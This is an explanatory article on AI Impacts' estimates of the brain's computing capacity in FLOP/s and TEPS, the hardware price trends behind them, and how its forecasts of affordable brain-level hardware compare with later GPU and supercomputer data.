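# AI Impacts' estimates of brain computation and hardware price trends

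## Why compare the price of computers with the human brain?

Between 2015 and 2020 AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, published web pages estimating how much computing hardware would match a human brain and what that hardware would cost. The pages follow an older method of forecasting, in which a forecaster guesses how much computation the brain performs, extends the trend of falling computer prices, and looks for the year when somebody could afford that much computing. That year is a rough guide to when human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the tasks a human brain does, will arrive.

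Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by structured argument, which they narrowed to AI when they saw how little had been researched or written about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Grace then worked part-time, rebuilt the website with a donation for that purpose, according to MIRI's *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015). One premise of the project was that the details of AI's arrival matter, since having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy. Early on, a report on AI timelines from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, relied heavily on what Grace and Christiano had published.

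AI Impacts has shrunk since October 2023, when it had four full-time staff. All four are now past contributors, and the group lists Grace, who is still at MIRI, as its only researcher. The research pages moved to a wiki in early 2023. The newest post on the group's blog, about a survey of AI researchers, is from October 2025, and the one before it is from December 2024. Nobody has kept the hardware pages up to date, so the "current" prices on them are mostly from 2015 or 2017. One of these pages carries a notice that its contents may have been wrong even in 2015.

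### Neurons, FLOP/s and dollars

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal by sending brief electrical pulses, called spikes, down an output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, the connections through which a spike influences other neurons. A common round figure for the whole brain is 100 trillion synapses. Nobody knows how much of this activity counts as computation. Some of the firing might, for instance, only keep neurons ready to fire.

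The usual measure of computer performance is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second (AI Impacts writes it FLOPS). A floating-point number is stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and a floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of such numbers. A chip's FLOP/s depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. The same chip does more operations per second on 16-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones. A brain does not do floating-point arithmetic, so "the brain's FLOP/s" means the speed of a computer that could do the brain's job. A reader commenting under AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* complained that it gives its figures without stating their precision. The complaint is fair, but the problem is small compared with the other uncertainties.

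Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware. A machine is easier to compare with a worker's wage if its price is expressed per FLOP/s per hour, which is the purchase price of one FLOP/s divided by the machine's working life in hours. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* uses a purchase price of $3 × 10⁻⁹ per FLOP/s and a working life of five years, or about 44,000 hours, so the hourly price is about $7 × 10⁻¹⁴ per FLOP/s. Grace used the rounder figure of $10⁻¹³ in her own calculations. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines "human-level hardware" as hardware that performs as many computations per second as a brain at no greater cost than a human.

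### How much does hardware matter?

Grace (2015) argues in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, an April blog post, that the arrival of human-level hardware matters for predicting human-level AI. If the brain runs on fairly easy algorithmic ideas, then hardware is the main thing missing, and once a large project can afford as much of it as a brain has, somebody will try a few brain-like programs and get something about as good as a brain. If the brain instead depends on algorithmic ideas nobody has found, a brain-sized computer is just a large computer, and making up for the missing ideas by brute force would take "unimaginable warehouses of hardware". Grace expected the truth to lie somewhere between, and saw no consensus on where. But as long as hardware might be the main thing missing, human-level AI should be considered more likely than usual to arrive in the years around the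 arrival of human-level hardware.

Conversely, if hardware passed the brain's level of computation some time ago and human-level AI did not follow, then hardware cannot be almost all that human-level AI requires. In that case, human-level AI is probably further off than one would otherwise have thought.

Two months earlier, in *How AI timelines are estimated*, Grace (2015) had been more skeptical of this style of forecast. It treats hardware and software as separate, fixed requirements, when programmers can often trade one for the other. In her example, the strong Go program MoGo reached a given playing strength with enough hardware for 64 simulated games, while the weaker FatMan needed enough for 1,024, though each of FatMan's simulations probably took less hardware. Computers also reached human-level chess well before they had as much hardware as a brain, because engineers wrote a more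 efficient chess player than evolution had produced.

How well the arrival date of human-level hardware predicts that of human-level AI depends on how much hardware better software can save. If a huge improvement in software saves only a little hardware, then good and bad designs alike will need roughly a brain's worth of computing, and the hardware date is a good guide to the AI date. If a modest improvement in software saves a great deal of hardware, the hardware date is close to useless. Grace had data on this trade-off only for Go and parts of chess, and concluded that the probability of human-level AI around the arrival of human-level hardware "only seems moderately elevated", which is a weaker claim than people usually take from such comparisons.

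The price of human-level hardware also leaves out the cost of producing the first system, since it covers only running a finished one. Open Philanthropy later explained this in terms of machine learning. Somebody has to train a system before anyone can use it, and training means running it a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, trained on about 5 million games.

### Five estimates and their prices

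Grace had no brain estimate of her own in April 2015, so she priced other people's.

The lowest estimate came from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. About a million fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or motion in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such signal, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS.

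Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue processed chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because nobody has measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply. Grace also worried that the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain, that it may do more than the programs reproduce, and that size may be a poor guide to computation. The estimate also depends on the scaling factor. In an earlier attempt, described in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations per second, a tenth of the later number.

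Moravec estimated the brain's computation at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Grace converted this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s using an empirical formula from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89, where an MFLOPS is a million FLOP/s. At $10⁻¹³ per FLOP/s-hour, that much hardware cost about $3 an hour. Grace remarked that if Moravec was right and hardware mattered far more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

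The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough for "functional emulation of human intelligence". Grace treated a calculation as roughly one floating-point operation, and so put the price of this much computing at $1,000 an hour.

The remaining three figures, from Sandberg and Bostrom in 2008, are far larger because they estimate the computation needed to emulate a brain, which means simulating its physical workings closely enough that the simulation behaves as the brain does. The amount depends on how much detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a model of neurons passing spikes through synapses, 10²² for one that follows the electrical state of many small compartments within each cell, and 10²⁵ for one that also tracks the cell's chemistry. Participants in their workshop considered these three levels of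 detail the most plausible.

Take the 10¹⁸ figure through the whole calculation:

- 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × $10⁻¹³ per FLOP/s-hour = $10⁵, so the hardware costs $100,000 an hour.
- A worker at $100 an hour is cheaper by a factor of 1,000, which is three factors of ten.
- The tenfold time, the number of years in which price-performance improves by a factor of ten, was about four years on AI Impacts' reading of the previous quarter-century.
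- Three factors of ten at four years each make 12 years, and 2015 plus 12 is 2027.

The same steps give the other rows.

| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour, April 2015 | Year cost reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | about 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | about 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
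| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical detail | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

The range from $3 to $1 trillion an hour spans a factor of about 300 billion. If prices steadily fall tenfold every four years, they take 46 years to cover that range, which is why Grace could describe the date as lying in "a half-century long haze" and still think the exercise worthwhile. If each tenfold fall took eight years instead, the 2027 in the table would become 2039 and the 2055 would become 2095.

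Sandberg and Bostrom had forecast that $1 million would buy enough hardware between 2019 and 2044 if supercomputer price trends continued, or between 2042 and 2087 if price trends for ordinary computers continued. Grace called her dates basically in line with these, which is loosely true. For the spiking network, her date of 2027 is eight years after their supercomputer date of 2019 and fifteen years before their ordinary-computer date of 2042.

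The table's five estimates cover more than one quantity. Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's job by any method that works, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the power needed to simulate the brain itself. *On AI and Compute* makes this distinction and argues for the lower figures, on the grounds that the detail of a simulation is irrelevant to how much useful computing a brain does. For forecasting AI in general, as opposed to brain emulation, this seems right, and it narrows the range to $3 to $1,000 an hour, though Moravec's and Kurzweil's numbers could still be wrong.

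### What counts as affordable

Moravec expected suitable computers in the 2020s. Grace, using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computation, found that the hardware had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour human in about 2009. The dates differ because Moravec and Grace made different assumptions about how much anyone would pay. Their hardware prices were similar, since Moravec's 1997 graph, extended to 2015, implies about $1 for a billion FLOP/s, and Grace's figure was $3.

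Moravec thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, and he guessed that this would happen at about $1,000. He expected supercomputers to have the necessary power sooner, but their owners needed them for physical simulations that nothing else could run. He saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to make one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available."

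Grace thought this far too low. Spread $1,000 over a few years of 40-hour weeks and the machine costs $0.16 an hour, while the work it does could earn several hundred times that. Her own threshold was about $1 million, the rough value of a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker at $50 an hour. Between $1,000 and $1 million lie three factors of ten, so the choice moves the date by 12 years at a four-year tenfold time. (In her February post the same gap was worth around fifteen.)

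The $1 million figure assumes that the machine runs around the clock. Three years contain about 26,000 hours, which cost $1.3 million at $50 an hour, while a 40-hour week would bring the total to only about $310,000. Using the lower figure shifts the estimated date by two or three years, but Grace still has the better argument. Moravec's point about supercomputers is a good reason to doubt that anyone would spend $20 million to replace one ordinary worker, but not a reason to wait until the price falls to $1,000. AI Impacts later used a slightly higher threshold of $2.6 million, the cost of three years of round-the-clock human labor at $100 an hour.

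A worker's wage may also not be the right yardstick for the first such machine, because a developer might pay far more than that to be first. Grace suggested reviewing how much organisations will generally spend on large, valuable, risky projects, and thought this was perhaps the easiest part of such forecasts to improve.

### The standing estimate, and where its numbers came from

AI Impacts' costs page, which collects its results, estimates the brain's arithmetic capacity at 10^13.5 to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Matching hardware would cost between $100,000 and $30 quadrillion to buy, or from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour over five years. These estimates use the same brain range as those of April 2015, with slightly lower hardware prices.

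The figures for storage are very different. AI Impacts estimated that the brain holds 10 to 100 terabytes of data. At $30 a terabyte, that much disk space costs $300 to $3,000, or $0.007 to $0.07 an hour. Disk prices had barely fallen since 2011, but that hardly matters when the cost is this low. The estimate covers only secondary memory, which is slow but holds a lot of data. A running brain-equivalent would presumably need much of its data in faster, more expensive memory, so the true cost of storage is likely higher.

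By AI Impacts' own account, its FLOP/s range for the brain deserves little weight. "We have not investigated the brain's performance in FLOPS in detail", the group wrote, adding that it had not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. It collected other people's estimates, which run from 10¹² to 10²⁸, and warned that some did not look credible even at first glance. A later addition, from the technologist Eric Drexler, puts the brain's basic functional capacity below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would have cost less than $100 an hour at Grace's 2015 prices. Carlsmith (2020) later investigated the question in detail in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. AI Impacts focused its own work on a different measure, the speed at which the brain moves information, and *Brain performance in TEPS* puts the price of matching it at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

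## How did AI Impacts measure the brain in TEPS, and has its cost forecast held?

TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how fast a computer can follow the links (edges) between points (nodes) in a very large network, or graph. This takes hardly any arithmetic. The computer spends most of its time locating and fetching the next piece of data, often from another processor, so its score mainly reflects how well it moves data. The Graph 500, a public ranking of computers by TEPS, began in 2010 because some supercomputer specialists thought that machines had become far better at calculating than at moving data, and that the usual ranking by FLOP/s hid this.

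In the test, a program generates a random list of edges, builds a graph from it, and picks 64 starting nodes at random. It runs a breadth-first search from each one, visiting all the starting node's neighbours, then all of their neighbours, and so on, and recording for every node which earlier node led to it. The program then checks that this record is correct. The score is roughly the number of edges in the graph divided by the time one search took. Bigger machines are tested on bigger graphs. Scores are usually given in GTEPS, or billions of TEPS.

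### Why count messages?

A brain cannot run this test, but it is also a network, so AI Impacts treated each neuron as a node, each synapse as an edge, and each spike passing through a synapse as one traversal. This approach is attractive because spikes can be counted, unlike the brain's "operations", and they seem to carry nearly all of its long-distance signals. AI Impacts knew of no earlier estimate of the brain's total communication, so its own could serve as a fairly independent check on the estimates by Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom. It also expected specialised chips to speed up communication less than arithmetic, which would make a forecast based on general-purpose computers less likely to give too late a date, but it had not investigated this.

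All of this matters much more if communication is what limits the brain, and AI Impacts gave three reasons to think so:

- The brain is a large computer, and large computers tend to run short of communication before they run short of arithmetic. Doubling the number of processors more than doubles the number of connections they need in order to talk to each other quickly.
- Computing tasks that resemble the brain's, such as running large neural networks, tend to hit the same limit.
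- The brain spends a lot on communication. Axons, the neurons' output fibres, make up much of its mass, and AI Impacts put communication's share of its energy at 10% or more.

The last of these arguments is weaker than it looks. The brain's heavy use of energy on axons is evidence that communication is valuable, but the same reasoning applies to everything else the brain uses energy on, and a share of at least 10% leaves room for many other uses. The argument from large computers is stronger, since the people who build them complain about communication limits. AI Impacts cautioned, though, that a computer designed differently from the brain might run into a different limit.

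### From synapses to TEPS

The estimate itself is one multiplication:

TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second at each synapse

AI Impacts multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second to estimate the brain's performance at 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The top of the range is about 36 times the bottom, mostly because the firing rate estimates vary by a factor of 20. Better synapse counts would therefore narrow the range very little.

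Sequoia, an IBM supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, topped the November 2014 ranking with 23.8 trillion TEPS. That is slightly above the bottom of the brain's range and about a twenty-seventh of the top. AI Impacts wrote that existing hardware could probably match a brain already, or at least reach a thirtieth of one. The magazine IEEE Spectrum presented the upper end of the range as the estimate in its headline, "Estimate: Human Brain 30 Times Faster than Best Supercomputers".

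The formula uses the average firing rate over synapses, but the 0.1 to 2 figure is an average over neurons. AI Impacts assumed that the two are similar. If half of all neurons fired twice a second and had three-quarters of the synapses, while the other half stayed silent, the average neuron would fire once a second but the average synapse would carry 1.5 spikes a second. An error of this kind is small compared with the factor of 20 between 0.1 and 2.

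The estimate also leaves out signalling inside neurons, so it may be too low. AI Impacts defended this by arguing that essentially all long-distance communication runs between neurons, and that long distances are what make communication resource-intensive.

Another assumption is that following one edge takes as much work as delivering one spike. A spike might carry more information, because its exact timing could matter. But doubling the number of distinguishable firing times adds only one bit to the message, and one of the page's authors expected the whole issue to change the result by less than a factor of two. The way some programs on the ranking are scored seems a more serious problem. These programs, which Graph500 labels "diropt" for direction-optimising, stop checking a node's links once they find one that reaches it, but the score still counts the skipped links. A brain simulation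 can't skip inputs this way, because whether a neuron fires depends on all the spikes it receives. The benchmark scores therefore somewhat overstate computers' performance relative to the brain.

Benchmark graphs also differ in shape from the brain. A benchmark node has 32 links on average and a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, while the largest benchmark graph of 2014 had about 2.2 trillion nodes, some twenty times the number of neurons in the brain. AI Impacts argued that this matters little because the work depends on the number of edges and how often the machine follows them. Ten connected nodes with ten links each, for example, behave much like one node with about ninety. It expected the total work to grow as edges × log(edges), so going from the benchmark's 35 trillion edges to the brain's 180 to 320 trillion would raise the work per edge by only 5 to 7%. Random graphs should also be especially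 hard to process, so a brain with many local connections should be easier. These are good arguments about time, but they leave out memory, which affects the price.

### What a TEPS cost in 2015

For *The cost of TEPS*, AI Impacts looked for prices for the top eight machines on the ranking and found five. It spread each price over a five-year life and added electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a cheap industrial rate. Some machines had run the test on only part of their hardware (Tianhe-2 used 6% of its cores), so AI Impacts also calculated a cost scaled to the cores in use.

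| Machine | GTEPS | Price, millions | Cost per GTEPS-hour | Scaled to cores used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | 23,751 | $250 | $0.26 | $0.26 |
| K computer | 19,585 | $1,000 | $1.20 | $1.13 |
| Mira | 14,982 | $50 | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Tianhe-2 | 2,061 | $390 | $4.75 | $0.30 |
| Blue Joule | 1,427 | $55 | $0.91 | $0.46 |

Sequoia's $250 million price, spread over five years, comes to $5,704 an hour, and its 7,890 kilowatts of power add $395. Dividing the total by 23,751 GTEPS gives $0.26 per GTEPS-hour. Mira appears to cost a third as much, but its $50 million price was a projection from an unknown source, and its laboratory paid for it out of a $180 million grant. AI Impacts chose Sequoia because the laboratory that bought it gave the price after the purchase. As a rough check, AI Impacts did the same calculation for an iPad 3, which sold for $350 and reached 0.03 GTEPS, and again got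 $0.26. These estimates exclude staff, buildings and software.

At $0.26 per GTEPS-hour, matching the brain's 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. The price had to fall by a factor of 47 to 1,700 to reach $100 an hour. AI Impacts assumed that prices fall tenfold every four years, so this would take between 4 × log₁₀(47) = 6.7 years and 4 × log₁₀(1,700) = 12.9 years. Its summary gives this as "seven to fourteen years", meaning 2022 to 2029.

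AI Impacts took the four-year figure from the price trend for FLOP/s because the TEPS ranking was too new to show a trend. The top TEPS score had risen more than a thousandfold in two years and then gone flat, and the rise came mostly from people testing existing machines for the first time and learning to program the benchmark. But the eight leading machines all delivered about 1 to 2 GTEPS for each trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s), so AI Impacts assumed that the prices of TEPS and FLOP/s would fall together. This was the weakest step in the forecast, because similar ratios among machines of the same period are not evidence that the ratio stays the same over time, and because IBM's Blue Gene/Q design dominated the top of the list.

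### The forecast against the machines of 2025

The top score grew slowly after 2014. Fujitsu (2024) reported 204 trillion TEPS for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, the first score above 200 trillion. NVIDIA's eos-dfw doubled that in November 2025, reaching 410 trillion TEPS on 8,192 H100 chips at a CoreWeave data centre in Dallas. It still ranked first in June 2026, according to *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (MEXT, 2026), the Japanese science ministry's summary of the rankings. Its score is 17 times Sequoia's and about two-thirds of the top of the estimated range for the brain.

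The forecast was about price, though. At a tenfold drop every four years, the price should have fallen about 500-fold between early 2015 and November 2025, to $0.0005 per GTEPS-hour. The record run averaged 50 GTEPS per H100, so for the forecast to hold, each chip would have to cost 2.6 cents an hour, including its share of the server, network and electricity.

Electricity alone costs more than that. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by TEPS per watt, lists the Japanese machine TSUBAME4.0 as drawing 394 kilowatts on 128 nodes. Each node holds four H100s, so that is about 770 watts per chip, or 3.9 cents an hour at AI Impacts' electricity price. If the chips in Dallas draw a similar amount, the record machine would have cost more than the trend predicted even if its hardware had been free.

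NVIDIA claimed three times the performance per dollar of a comparable top-ten machine but published no costs, so the H100 prices in this table are assumptions. The purchase prices include a share of the server and network and are spread over five years, with electricity added.

| H100 cost | Per GTEPS-hour | Fall since 2015 | Brain, low end, per hour | Brain, high end, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
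| Buy at $10,000 | $0.005 | 49-fold | $96 | $3,400 |
| Buy at $40,000 | $0.019 | 14-fold | $340 | $12,000 |
| Rent at $2 an hour | $0.040 | 6.5-fold | $720 | $26,000 |
| Four-year trend | $0.0005 | 500-fold | $9 | $340 |

At purchase prices above about $10,500, even the low end of the brain's range still cost more than $100 an hour on this machine in late 2025, three years after the forecast's earliest date. At $40,000, the cost has fallen tenfold about every nine and a half years since 2015, instead of every four. The forecast's later dates have not arrived, but to meet them the cost would have to fall about another 120-fold by 2029.

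Some of the fall in price per TEPS that did happen came from software. Eos, an older NVIDIA machine, reached about 12 GTEPS per H100. The Dallas machine reached 31 GTEPS per H100 in June 2025 and 50 in November, after NVIDIA's engineers had written software that lets the GPUs send messages to each other without going through the CPUs. Better software may lower the price again on the same chips.

A record run is also not necessarily the cheapest source of TEPS. Tianhe-HNU, a single computer in Changsha, scores 1,845 GTEPS on 83 watts, so ten of them would nominally match the low end of the brain estimate. But its graph has only about a billion edges, and ten separate computers searching small graphs would do little of the long-distance communication that TEPS was chosen to capture.

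Memory causes the opposite problem. It would take 360 H100s to match the low-end estimate of the brain's TEPS. Their 45 servers would have about 120 terabytes of memory, or two-thirds of a byte for each of 180 trillion synapses. Just recording which of 86 billion neurons a synapse leads to takes 37 bits, nearly five bytes. The record run's graph had 35 trillion edges. With the same memory per edge, a machine holding the brain's graph would have to be five to nine times as large as the record machine, and would cost $40,000 to $71,000 an hour if each chip cost $40,000. AI Impacts' low-end price had the same flaw in 2015, since it was the price of three-quarters of a Sequoia. Fugaku has run a graph closer to the brain's in size, with about 141 trillion edges.

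### Converting TEPS to FLOP/s

AI Impacts also used the ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s in supercomputers to convert its brain estimate into FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio, 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS correspond to 0.9 to 33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is mostly between Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁸ for a spiking network. AI Impacts gives the ratio as 1.7 GTEPS per TFLOP/s, the mean of the eight supercomputers, but divides by 1.9, the median. Dividing by 1.7 would raise the range only slightly, to 1.1 to 37.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

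The choice of machine matters much more. TOP500, the ranking by FLOP/s, lists Eos at 121,400 TFLOP/s, or about 36 per H100. Dividing the record run's 50 GTEPS per chip by that figure gives 1.4 GTEPS per TFLOP/s, close to the 2015 ratio. Eos's own TEPS score gives a ratio of 0.3, and the supercomputer Frontier has a ratio of about 0.02. With Frontier's ratio, the brain estimate becomes roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

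The choice of arithmetic precision changes the brain estimate by a similar amount. The TOP500 figures are for 64-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, which is more typical of AI programs, the H100's specified peak is nearly 1,000 TFLOP/s. With the same TEPS, its ratio is then 0.05, and the brain estimate rises to between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Part of that increase comes from comparing a peak speed with a measured one. The estimate changes without any new information about the brain because the conversion depends on how much arithmetic a computer maker supplied alongside a given amount of communication. AI Impacts noted that it had not investigated whether the brain's ratio is similar.

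## How fast has computing become cheaper, and when was brain-level hardware expected to be affordable?

The FLOP/s and TEPS forecasts both assume that computing gets ten times cheaper every four years. AI Impacts published the four-year figure in March 2015 and checked it against newer data in 2017 and 2020. Both times, most of its measures showed much slower progress.

### The evidence for four years

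AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four records of computing prices. In 2001, the economist William Nordhaus measured computing with a mix of additions and multiplications roughly equivalent to MIPS. He found that the computing a dollar bought had grown 55% a year since 1940, or tenfold in about five years, and about 80% a year in the 1980s and 1990s, or tenfold in four. Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate set of processor prices and found that tenfold growth in MIPS per dollar took 5.6 years in the long run and 3.5 years in the most recent period. Muehlhauser and Rieber, whose data ran to 2014, put the time for tenfold growth at about five years since 1940 and four since 2000. Wikipedia's list of the cheapest ways to buy a billion FLOP/s shows tenfold growth every four years overall and every three since 1997.

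The four records agree less than they seem to. Nordhaus relied on data that Moravec had collected, as did Muehlhauser and Rieber, and only two of the records went past 2002. Three of the four recent figures are for MIPS or something close to it, but AI Impacts wanted to forecast the price of FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom found that this price had taken 7.7 years to fall tenfold over the long run. The only recent series for FLOP/s was Wikipedia's, which AI Impacts called dubious because its 2015 price was more than ten times lower than any other the group had found, and the group could not substantiate it after half an hour of trying. So four years for a tenfold fall in price was a reasonable estimate for MIPS on ordinary processors but a much less reliable one for FLOP/s.

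### Slower progress after 2011

Checking whether a trend has held for the last few years takes better data than drawing the trend. Grace (2017) pointed out that a chart covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude still looks right if single points are off by a factor of a thousand, but errors that large would hide any recent change. She called looking up recent prices "a real mess".

AI Impacts (2017) settled on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, because they were far cheaper per FLOP/s than other hardware. It used two sources:

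- Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi chips supplied peak speeds at single precision (32 bits) and launch prices. The best price-performance had improved by somewhere between threefold in eight years and tenfold in ten, so the tenfold time was 10 to 16 years.
- Passmark, a benchmarking company, publishes a list of the best-value GPUs at current prices. AI Impacts collected old copies of the list and followed the 95th percentile of the top 50, because the very best entries appeared and disappeared in a way that looked like error. The tenfold time was 12 years.

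Both series were slow throughout the period from 2011 to 2017, and neither slowed down during it. AI Impacts also warned of a bias in its method. It had caught mistakes mostly by investigating unbelievable results, so any mistakes it missed probably made the results more believable.

The third study, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), written mainly by Asya Bergal, had much more data, with 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020. The prices came from Passmark, which apparently took them from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. Bergal matched them to each chip's peak speed and adjusted for inflation. She then dropped the lowest 5% of prices in every ten-day period (30 days for 16-bit arithmetic), since a brief discount on a few cards would hardly affect AI, and fitted an exponential trend to the lowest remaining prices. She used a larger dataset of 319,147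 prices only as a check because some of it was plainly wrong. For example, it listed a card as on sale in 2014 that wasn't released until 2016.

| Arithmetic | Tenfold time, launch prices | Tenfold time, street prices | 95% interval, street prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision (32-bit) | 12.5 years | 17 years | 16.3 to 18.1 |
| Half precision (16-bit) | 8 years | 10 years | 8.8 to 11 |
| Half-precision fused multiply-add | 4 years | 4.5 years | 4 to 5.2 |

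A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c in one step. Neural networks do an enormous number of these, and in 2017 Nvidia started adding Tensor Cores, circuits that do only this kind of arithmetic, to its GPUs. AI Impacts preferred the street prices because they were closer to what people paid, and rounded the last figure to five years.

### Why the answers differ

How fast computing gets cheaper depends most on the precision of the arithmetic. A chip has room for a limited number of transistors, and those that do 16-bit arithmetic take space from those that do 32-bit arithmetic. As machine learning grew, chipmakers gave more of the space to low-precision arithmetic, so it got cheaper much faster. Bergal suspected that some of the gain was this kind of "catching up" rather than a more fundamental improvement in technology. AI Impacts had already seen the opposite effect at high precision in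 2017, when its price-performance figures for 64-bit arithmetic showed no progress over five years and even got worse.

The choice between launch and street prices accounts for a few years of the gap. Launch prices leave out later discounts on older cards. For example, the Radeon HD 5850 launched at $259 but cost $185 by March 2011. A street-price series that starts from a discounted price has less far to fall. Different starting dates also account for part of the gap, since the launch-price figure for single precision rises from 12.5 to 13.5 years if the data begin in 2011.

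Cryptocurrency mining explains very little of the slow fall in GPU prices. Miners bought so many GPUs in 2017 that prices rose, but when Bergal excluded single-precision data after 2016, the estimated time for a tenfold price fall only went from 17 years to 16. The same check at half precision is weak evidence. It covers just two years, and at the 14% annual fall AI Impacts reports for that period, a tenfold fall would take 15 years, not the 8 years AI Impacts gives.

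The estimated trend also depends on whether one counts all chips or only the best-value ones. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and estimated that 32-bit performance per dollar rose tenfold every 8.2 years. Using only the best-value GPU of each month gave 9.8 years, closer to AI Impacts' results. The 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used gave 6.9 years, but the interval ran from 5.1 to 10.4, and Epoch suspected that the trend was faster partly because laboratories chose better chips over time.

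Epoch found no significant difference between 16-bit and 32-bit trends, and objected that Bergal's fast figure for fused multiply-adds rested on only nine data points. The objection is a good one, because a few Tensor Core chips improved price-performance about threefold at once, and recording the prices of those same chips every month doesn't add evidence of a lasting trend. But the 17-year figure is also a poor guide, at least for AI, because it tracks a kind of arithmetic that AI programs were moving away from. Epoch's range of roughly seven to ten years was the better forecast in 2022.

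### The hundredfold price drop between 2015 and 2017

AI Impacts also published pages listing computing prices at the time. *2015 FLOPS prices* lists the cheapest hardware at about $3 per billion FLOP/s, and *Current FLOPS prices* (2017) gives a range of $0.03 to $3. Taken at face value, these figures mean the lowest price fell a hundredfold in two and a half years, though AI Impacts thought at the time that a tenfold fall took 10 to 16 years.

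AI Impacts did not believe this and attributed the gap to "error and noise". In its later data, GPU prices had been below $1 since 2008, so the 2015 figure looked too high, but the group never worked out why.

The gap between $3 and $0.03 is probably mostly due to the two pages measuring different things. The $3 figure used speeds measured in benchmark tests and included the price of a CPU along with the GPU. The $0.03 figure divided the price of the GPU alone by the peak speed on a specification sheet, and AI Impacts thought that speed could be up to ten times too high. The precision was probably different as well. The 2015 page used LINPACK and DGEMM, which are normally 64-bit tests, whereas the $0.03 was for 32-bit arithmetic. At 64 bits, the 2017 page gives $0.30 to $0.80, and a gap of up to tenfold between peak and measured speed is enough to account for the remaining difference from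 $3.

Grace calculated all her April 2015 forecast dates from the $3 price. She assumed that prices fall tenfold every four years, so if $3 was ten times too high for the arithmetic that AI needs, every date in her table should be four years earlier.

### Chip prices since 2020

Recent studies of the data-centre chips that AI companies buy, mostly at 16-bit precision or lower, find faster progress than AI Impacts did in 2017. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years while launch prices doubled every five. Together these imply that speed per dollar doubled about every two years and grew tenfold in 6.6 years. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a 30% annual fall in the price of 16-bit arithmetic, which amounts to a tenfold fall in 6.5 years.

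Some of this is still the one-time gain from Tensor Cores. The V100 of 2017, the first Nvidia chip to have them, cost $92 per trillion FLOP/s, and the B200 of 2024 costs $16 to $18 in Zheng and colleagues' figures. The price therefore fell about 22% a year, a rate that would make computing ten times cheaper in a little over nine years.

Zheng and colleagues also measured each chip's performance per dollar at the lowest precision it supports. On that measure, performance per dollar grows tenfold every 4.4 years, close to the old trend. But this counts every move to shorter numbers as progress, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that mixing precisions in this way nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement. Such moves also can't continue for long, because Nvidia's newest chips already do 4-bit arithmetic and the length of the numbers can be halved at most twice more.

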